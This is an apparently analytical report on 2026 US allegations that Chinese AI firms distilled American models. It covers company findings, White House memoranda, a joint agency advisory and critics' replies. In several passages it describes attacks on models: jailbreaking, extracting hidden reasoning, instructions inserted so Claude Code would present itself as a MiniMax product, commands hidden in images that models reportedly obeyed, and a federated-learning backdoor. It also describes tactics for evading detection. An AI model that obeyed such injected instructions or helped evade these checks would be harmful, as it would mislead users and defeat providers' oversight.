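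OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. It was unsure whether the rest was related, so the 15,000 users may not all have been working for Moonshot. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm parts of the companies' accounts. Researchers have bought access from transfer stations, which confirms that the stations exist. In August, outside researchers also reported to OpenAI a weakness like the one it described in September, which independently supports the claim that hidden reasoning could leak in this way. Neither fact shows that a particular Chinese company ran a particular campaign.

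To accept the companies' accounts of these campaigns, the public has to trust their reading of their own logs. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address that other investigators can look up for a fraudulent dating-app business, but it has no such list for the seven distillation cases. It is reasonable to keep some of this private, because publishing the signs that exposed a campaign would tell its operators what to change, and customers' conversations may contain personal data. Still, outsiders can't recount the 151 million exchanges or check that the metadata pointed to Alibaba.

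Attribution is harder when companies share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The pool an account belongs to is thus poor evidence of who sent a request, so Anthropic must rely on the request's content or metadata. A match with an employee's profile is better evidence, but does not by itself prove that the employer ordered the work. Attribution is strongest when several signs agree, as Anthropic said they did for MiniMax.

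Just Security argued that OpenAI's February memo corroborated the pattern Anthropic described. The memo supports the claim that DeepSeek's employees sought disguised access to American models, since the two companies were watching different systems, but it cannot confirm Anthropic's counts. American developers also share information about campaigns, so a second company's accusation may not be fully independent of the first.

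The accusers have a commercial interest in being believed. Chinese developers offer cheap alternatives to their products, and sanctions or tighter export controls would hurt those competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent accusations to members of Congress, who can write new restrictions into law. Anthropic also used its February post to defend export controls on chips, arguing that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on extracted capabilities and that large-scale extraction itself needed advanced chips. Counts of exchanges cannot establish how much Chinese progress depended on extraction.

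The same commercial interest also gives the companies a reason to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing and to the question of whether it could defend its lead. A company hoping to sell shares gains little by announcing that a competitor used 151 million of its model's answers to copy its product. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the companies' claims about what distillation achieved, or what Washington should do about it, than to suspect them of inventing the traffic.

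### What the accused companies replied

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about OpenAI's February memo. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June or after the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This leaves outsiders without the companies' explanation of the accounts and traffic, though it is not an admission.

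The most specific denial concerned Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in mid-July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, responded on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

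Xian's argument is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Fable's answers contributed to the last stage of training, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can take much less than 15 days. The window may also have been longer than he suggested. Anthropic had disabled Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so at least some customers must have had access before then.

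Anthropic's September allegations also have little to do with Fable. The company attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and said the campaigns it had found targeted its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to other models. Anthropic's published findings therefore do not support Kratsios's claim about Fable. Xian's timing argument does not apply to Anthropic's claim about Opus, because the Opus models were available well before K3's release.

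Other critics objected to the lack of evidence and to the word "theft". Shen quoted AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar but broader case, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, pointed to the short interval between the releases, and added, without naming any, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, after three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, the ministry again rejected the accusations and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

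Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is widely used, but it accuses the Chinese companies of using false identities, stolen payment cards and other people's API credentials to get answers it had refused to sell them. The ministry did not mention these accusations in its July statement.

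## What has the US government committed to and published?

In 2026 the federal government set out its position on distillation in a memorandum from the White House science office in April (NSTM-4), a memorandum from President Trump in June (NSPM-11) and a joint advisory from three security agencies in September. None of these documents requires AI companies to do anything, but the president's memorandum gave officials a deadline for forming partnerships with companies.

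### The four commitments in NSTM-4

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. Asia Times also quoted him as saying that they used jailbreaking, or wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026), although Anthropic had publicly accused three in February.

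Kratsios conceded that distilled models fall short of the originals and argued that their abilities might not hold up over time, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. But he worried that they could match American models on selected benchmarks at a much lower cost. He also warned that distillers could remove safety protections and the mechanisms meant to keep a model politically neutral, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

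The memorandum made four commitments, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes. The government would:

1. share information with American AI companies about attempts at industrial-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved;
2. enable companies to coordinate better against it;
3. work with industry on best practices for detecting, limiting and remedying it;
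4. explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable.

These commitments have no dates and no agency assigned to carry them out. The first is the easiest to check, since a company either receives a warning or does not. The fourth is the weakest, because officials could keep it by considering penalties without ever imposing any. Kratsios's office also has little power to enforce the memorandum. It advises the president and coordinates policy, but it does not run the intelligence agencies that might identify a distiller or the departments that impose sanctions. The memorandum is best read as a statement of policy to the rest of the government.

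Writers at Lawfare doubted that the plan would have Chinese laboratories "shaking in their boots". IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank policy memo, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. An article in Just Security defended the open wording of the fourth commitment. If penalties are discretionary rather than automatic, officials can offer to withhold them from a company that stops its campaigns. That bargain works only if Chinese companies expect to be penalized otherwise, and the article accepted that Washington's past responses to Chinese intellectual-property theft give reason for doubt.

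### NSPM-11 and the missing testing centre

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. It mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described protection from foreign theft and manipulation as its other aim. One paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the defence secretary (now officially the Secretary of War), the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days (by 3 October). The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks".

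The memorandum suggests that the partners could work together to share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, vet staff, research security problems too large for companies alone, and protect data centres. It also allows the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. Most of these measures would do more against insiders and intruders than against distillers. Vetting employees, for example, does not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers. Threat intelligence could help a great deal, though, because an intelligence agency may be able to find out who is behind a reseller's accounts when the model's owner sees only the reseller.

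The president can give orders to the officials he named, but companies may decline to take part. The officials could also leave intelligence sharing out of the partnerships, which "may include" it. The order depends on available funding and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. It also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which had directed the government to give companies timely warnings. NSTM-4 promises such warnings, but they are optional in NSPM-11, the document that carries the president's authority.

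Other parts of NSPM-11 may matter as much. The director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security, and the State Department must work out how to share the findings with allies. The president also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the measures against distillation may not be in the public text.

NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and CAISI did not co-issue the September advisory. CAISI's most relevant published work is a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American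 models. This fits Kratsios's warning about missing safeguards, but CAISI was not studying distillation, and a developer that put little work into safety would get a similar result without it.

### What the joint advisory alleges

On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies that, according to the agencies, had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The advisory is more detailed than earlier American accusations, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted. The table gives the models and skills as the agencies listed them, with details for Z.AI from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's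 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Fine-tuning" in the table is short for the agencies' term "supervised fine-tuning".

| Company and period | American models listed | Skills listed | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and 4.5; previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and its "Mini" and "Nano" versions; Grok 4 | Legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing from chain-of-thought drafts, agentic functions, answering questions, coaching and assistance, "functional creation", fine-tuning, creative and occupational writing | R1, V3 |
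| Moonshot, since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Image, 2.5 Pro, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba, late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation, combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning and distillation | Qwen |
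| MiniMax, late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun, late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5 Pro and Mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and its Codex version | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI, by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | – |

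The advisory lists StepFun, which is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. The agencies also covered Gemini and Grok, about which Google and xAI had published much less.

The advisory's list of skills for DeepSeek oddly omits mathematics and programming, for which R1 became famous. The agencies did write elsewhere in the advisory that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning, which supports both. Some of the activity they listed is not distillation. For instance, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. That may well break Anthropic's rules for users in China, but it does not by itself train a model. MiniMax also inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

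The agencies described the methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and added four that it lacked. SecureWorld listed them as evading regional and subscription limits, sending all requests through a central router, stripping identifying metadata automatically, and choosing the cheapest route to a model. Premium subscriptions help cut costs because a team can share a flat monthly fee priced for one person. StepFun, for example, spread its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. Some operators also checked whether the model's owner had started giving them worse answers.

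It is hard to tell how much of this the agencies established themselves. Their account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches one Anthropic had published in February, and they cited industry disclosures on networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may also have intelligence they cannot publish. But where the advisory repeats a company's finding, it does not independently confirm it.

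### Distillation as the "core", and what Beijing knew

The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. These are evidence of how much the companies wanted American models' answers, but like the companies' own counts of exchanges, they don't measure how much the answers improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of that total. The agencies could still be right, because a few well-chosen examples late in training can have a large effect.

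After the April memorandum, Just Security wrote that the public record did not yet show how much any particular laboratory depended on distillation. The later advisory named more companies and models but offered no better way to measure that dependence.

The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the cost of training V3, which had done much to alarm investors, was misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. They did not say what that data would have cost. DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying the chip-hours used in V3's official training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. People who quoted $5.6 million as the whole cost of building the model were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

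The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns, and SecureWorld called the phrase an inference, with no direct evidence of state coordination behind it. The allegations were in the news by February 2026, and the State Department reportedly sent China a formal message about them in April, so the Chinese government almost certainly knew of them by then. It would mean much more if officials had known in late 2024, but the agencies did not say when they thought Beijing found out.

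### Models that did not exist yet

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those 12 models existed.

| American model | Public release | Next R1 or V3 update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March |
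| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December |

Google released its Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring of 2025, also too late for the original R1. That leaves GPT-4 and GPT-4o as models DeepSeek could have used for it. OpenAI never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". If the agencies meant GPT-4o mini by "GPT-4 Mini", DeepSeek could have used that too, since it came out in July 2024. But they may equally have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out too late, in April 2025.

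Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for updated models, including R1-0528 and V3.1, which CAISI tested in the same evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If "V3" means the whole series, DeepSeek could have used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, which it released in December. The entry for MiniMax suggests that the agencies used names this loosely. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so any data from Gemini 3 Pro must have gone into a later version such as M2.1.

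This reading does not explain the agencies' dates, however. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them in the stated period, whichever version of V3 it was training. The agencies also described R1 as released in early 2025 and took the $5.6 million figure from the report on the original V3, so in those passages they clearly meant the first versions. They most likely combined evidence from a longer period and gave the wrong end date for it.

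Nearly everything on the list came after the model that shook markets in January 2025, so the list cannot explain that model. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it gives readers less reason to trust the details they cannot check. SecureWorld repeated the DeepSeek list without questioning the dates.

Moonshot's list also has problems. GPT-oss-20b is an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, modify and build on it. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account or a transfer station. OpenAI also left the model's reasoning traces visible, so there was no hidden reasoning to extract. Using this model is ordinary distillation, which the agencies call legitimate, so it does not belong on a list of restricted abilities. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the list appears to include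 one model twice. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions before the alleged start of Moonshot's campaign.

The advisory's most serious claim is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios made the same accusation in July, and the advisory adds the backing of three agencies. Anthropic's published findings about Moonshot concern its Claude Opus models. The agencies may have evidence from other sources, but the advisory does not explain how Moonshot got the data in the short time between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

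### What the agencies asked companies to do

The agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, and a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business.

The second is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers. A company might shorten the reasoning, take a different but correct route to the answer, or vary the style, any of which would make the answers less useful for training. The agencies advised companies not to tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew would switch to another account, but to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

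The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This is a serious problem because a business testing a model at scale can look much like a distiller, and customers can't appeal a change they don't know about. SecureWorld added that honest heavy users might now wonder whether their answers had been downgraded. A company could reduce the harm by changing only the style of its answers, or by acting only when it sees several signs of distillation, but either choice would stop fewer distillers.

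The third recommendation is to share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that sell access to many models through one API. This makes sense because a distiller that spreads its requests over five providers may look like a small customer to each. But as SecureWorld pointed out, the agencies did not specify who would bring these competitors together or what legal protection they would have.

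### Delivered since April

The advisory, published 138 days after NSTM-4, is the clearest thing the government has delivered. It describes tactics and names companies, as the first commitment promised, and its recommendations partly fulfil the third, which promised best practices. Anthropic and OpenAI probably learned little from the parts that resemble their own reports, but cloud providers and smaller developers, which see less of this traffic, stood to learn more. The agencies cleared the document for unrestricted sharing, so the accused companies could read it too. Warnings with details of a campaign still in progress would have to go to developers and cloud providers privately.

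There is less public evidence that the government has kept its promise to help companies coordinate. The deadline for the NSPM-11 partnerships passed on 3 October, but the memorandum did not require officials to announce them or report on their progress, so partnerships could exist without the public knowing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) records that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but NSTM-4 promised that the government would share information with companies.

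The advisory publicly named six companies but imposed no penalty on them. According to The Next Web, such documents tend to appear shortly before sanctions are discussed. The Chinese government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The day after the advisory was published, China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

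## Why do officials and companies want coordination, and what do critics say?

American officials and companies argue that distillation spares Chinese developers the cost of research, produces models without safeguards, strengthens the Chinese military and weakens export controls on chips. They also say no company can stop it alone. Critics dispute most of this, and some suspect coordination mainly protects the largest American developers from competition.

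### Research costs and the fairness dispute

A company that develops a frontier model pays for many failed experiments and has to recover the money from its customers. A distiller can learn from the finished model without repeating the failures. According to Anthropic, competitors can acquire powerful abilities this way in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation had made the Chinese companies' work much faster and cheaper, but gave no figures. If a distiller can then undercut the original developer, investors have less reason to fund the next model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi wrote that if the accusations are right, open-weight models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", meaning the companies that keep their weights private.

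Critics answer that American developers also built their models on work that other people paid for. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading about seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without consent, but it let the claims over pirated copies proceed. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. After Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies in February, Elon Musk mocked it for complaining about the loss of "the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders", as quoted in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the fullest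 Chinese critique of the American position.

Training on another model's answers is also common in the United States. In 2023, Stanford researchers built the small model Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and a Berkeley-led team built Vicuna from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) reports that Musk testified on 30 April 2026 that his company xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own. The September advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled.

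The Fudan analysts' other American example is weaker. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor can fairly be blamed for not disclosing this, but it did not extract anything Moonshot was withholding, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on.

The fairness objection seriously weakens the charge of "theft". A company that defends training on other people's books as fair use will struggle to explain why training on its model's answers, in which nobody holds copyright, is stealing. The objection is weaker against the narrower complaint that Chinese companies used false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic also got into trouble for improper access, over the pirated books, and paid for it, so holding Chinese developers to the same standard would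 not be hypocritical.

### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. Many also run separate programs that block such requests and answers. A distiller who collects answers to programming problems will see few refusals and will not receive the blocking programs. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warned that malicious actors could copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Anthropic thought distilled models were unlikely to keep those measures.

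Government tests have found gaps in Chinese models' safeguards. The 2025 jailbreaking test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 is still the most striking example, but results for newer models are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a company that the advisory accuses of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested.

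Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks. It completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts. The two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven of ten, but testers had switched off the blocking programs that protect the public versions. Kimi K3 was thus less capable than the best American models, but anyone could use its abilities with less resistance from safeguards.

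These tests do not show that distillation caused the gaps, because none of them compares the same model trained with and without distilled answers. In the Shanghai experiment, which comes closest to such a comparison, distillation lowered the student's average safety score only slightly, but that student had already had safety training. A developer who starts from a base model and adds no safety training might get a much worse result.

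Differences in safety among the accused companies suggest that their own choices matter a great deal. In tests by Ubicloud, a cloud company, Moonshot's Kimi effectively tied with Claude on standard safety benchmarks, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro averaged about 79 out of 100, against about 94 for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. The US agencies accuse both Moonshot and DeepSeek of extensive distillation, so distillation alone cannot explain why one did so much better. The firm Holistic AI earlier tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, and one of the four matched or beat Claude and GPT, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. A company that distills another model can choose whether to keep that model's refusals in the training data.

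Much of the danger comes from publishing the weights. CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals, however well the developer trained it to refuse. This is also true of American open-weight models. Supporters of action can reply that distillation gives open models stronger abilities sooner, which is true to the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation.

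### What the Jamestown review found about military use

Anthropic warned that foreign developers could pass extracted abilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. The US agencies made a similar argument in a September statement, quoted by Chen and Li, that linked distillation to Chinese "military and cyberattack capabilities" that could threaten the United States and its allies. The most detailed public evidence comes from Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026.

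Some of the papers plainly describe military or police researchers distilling American models. Members of one military unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code. They found no significant difference between the summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. A team at the North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier that it proposed for monitoring social media.

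These are modest tools, and the OpenAI models date from 2022. Cheung says the models are old because Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, and treats the papers as a minimum estimate of what researchers can do now. That is reasonable, but the delay does not show what the researchers did after writing the papers.

Other papers fit his argument poorly. Cheung describes one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to avoid detection in distillation attacks. According to its title, it is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, a method in which several parties train one model together. The researchers used distillation to hide their tampering with the shared model, which has little to do with extracting abilities from Claude or GPT. In another study, researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions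 of Claude reportedly followed them. This manipulated the models but involved no distillation. Three of the review's footnotes also appear to point to the wrong papers, which makes its claims harder to check.

For policing and surveillance, Cheung found that most researchers had distilled Chinese models. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group, for example, shrank a large security model to run inside street cameras and identify faces in a crowd. He argues that many of the Chinese models they used had themselves learned from Western models. His evidence is a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which jailbroken models' answers sometimes misidentified them. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. However, models can also pick up such statements from AI-written text on the web.

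Cheung himself concluded that distilling Western models is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". His review shows that people working for the Chinese military are interested in distillation and have tried it on American models, but it does not link any Chinese weapon or cyber operation to the campaigns that Anthropic or the US agencies described. Anthropic's September report comes closer to showing such a link, because it describes Moonshot passing Claude surveillance footage from a user who was probably military. Ending distillation would not deprive the Chinese military of American AI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, which Meta gives away.

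### Does distillation weaken chip controls or depend on chips?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress in AI. Distillation undermines these restrictions if learning from an American model's answers lets a developer make the same progress with fewer chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in April that Chinese laboratories lacked the chips to develop the models themselves, so "they prefer to simply steal them", as quoted by Asia Times.

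Anthropic also claims that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is compatible with the idea that distillation makes up for a shortage of chips if it reduces the number a developer needs without eliminating the need. The American company's servers produce the answers, but the distiller still needs chips to train its own model on them. Chip controls can therefore limit what a distiller does with its data, but they do little to limit how much it collects.

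Because of this link, IAPS wanted the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation when deciding which chips to let China buy. It also wanted officials to look at Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad, since rented chips can support distillation and free the companies' own chips for other work.

Critics see the same Chinese progress as evidence that the controls are failing. The Fudan analysts credit it to Chinese engineering, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. They have a good point, because a model's answers don't show how its owner built it, so DeepSeek could not have copied that design by asking Claude questions. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, similarly attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News.

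The controls may also be failing for the simpler reason that chips are being smuggled into China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in January 2025 that DeepSeek had bought large quantities of Nvidia chips through third countries, and IAPS cites reports that the company trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better enforcement could address smuggling, but if Chinese companies are advancing through their own innovation, even well-enforced controls may achieve less than their supporters hope.

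Anthropic's position is hard to test because its supporters can attribute fast Chinese progress to distillation and slow progress to the controls. Only a good estimate of how much distillation contributes could settle the matter, and Anthropic has not published one. On the day of the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the more limited claim that China could "never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. If he is right, distillation could narrow the American lead but not reverse it.

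### Why one company cannot see a whole campaign

A company could miss its share of an extraction campaign unless another company warned it, because each sees only part of the evidence. A developer sees the prompts that reach its own models, a cloud platform that resells those models may know who is paying, and a transfer station knows its customers. The US agencies wrote that Chinese companies spread their requests across providers to avoid detection at any single point, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

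Companies also have a commercial reason to want joint action. A company that closes a suspicious account loses the revenue, and the customer may move to a competitor that does not know about the closure. IAPS added that companies can make distillation harder, but only governments can impose penalties severe enough to make distillers give up.

Critics accept this argument more readily than the others. Their main concern is that competitors who exchange information about customers might also agree on whom to refuse, or expose private data. IAPS, which strongly supports coordination, acknowledged that antitrust and privacy law might be obstacles and wanted any exception to be narrow enough to preserve competition. The Fudan analysts noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum for safety research, and that detecting distillation was not on its published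 agenda.

### How Chinese officials and scholars answer

The Chinese government denies the alleged extraction. In its reply to the September advisory, the commerce ministry accused the US government of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said it was willing to discuss AI risks on equal terms.

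The ministry alleges a double standard because American companies also distil Chinese models, but it does not address whether the Chinese developers allowed this. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, and the ministry said that China's open-source models are available to companies everywhere. The charge would be stronger if the ministry had named an American company that broke a Chinese developer's terms.

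Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, objected to the security argument. He told the state newspaper *Global Times* that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security and links companies with the Chinese government and military to justify sanctions. Cheung's review partly supports him because it documents military interest in distillation but does not connect that interest to the companies' campaigns.

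The Fudan analysts argued that Washington had used the issue of distillation to align its own institutions, citing events in late April. On 22 April a House committee approved the Model Theft Act and other export-control bills, and a Senate committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Kratsios issued NSTM-4 the next day. The State Department also told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with foreign governments.

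This sequence shows that Congress and the administration took up the same cause at the same time. It is weak evidence of their motives, because officials who sincerely believed in the threat would have done much the same. They were also less closely aligned than the analysts suggest, since NSTM-4 did not assign its commitments to any agency.

Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung discusses, read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and judged their bans on distillation practically unenforceable. He proposed a compulsory licence in China that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. His conclusions are hard to reconcile with the official position, and his proposal implies that the owners have something worth paying for. But a Chinese law could not force an American company to open an account for a Chinese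 rival.

### Incumbents, open models and research

Some American critics share the Fudan analysts' suspicion that large companies want the government to protect their investments from cheaper rivals. An open letter discussed by the software developer Willison (2026) defended distillation and warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. These start-ups also have a commercial interest, because cheap models lower their costs.

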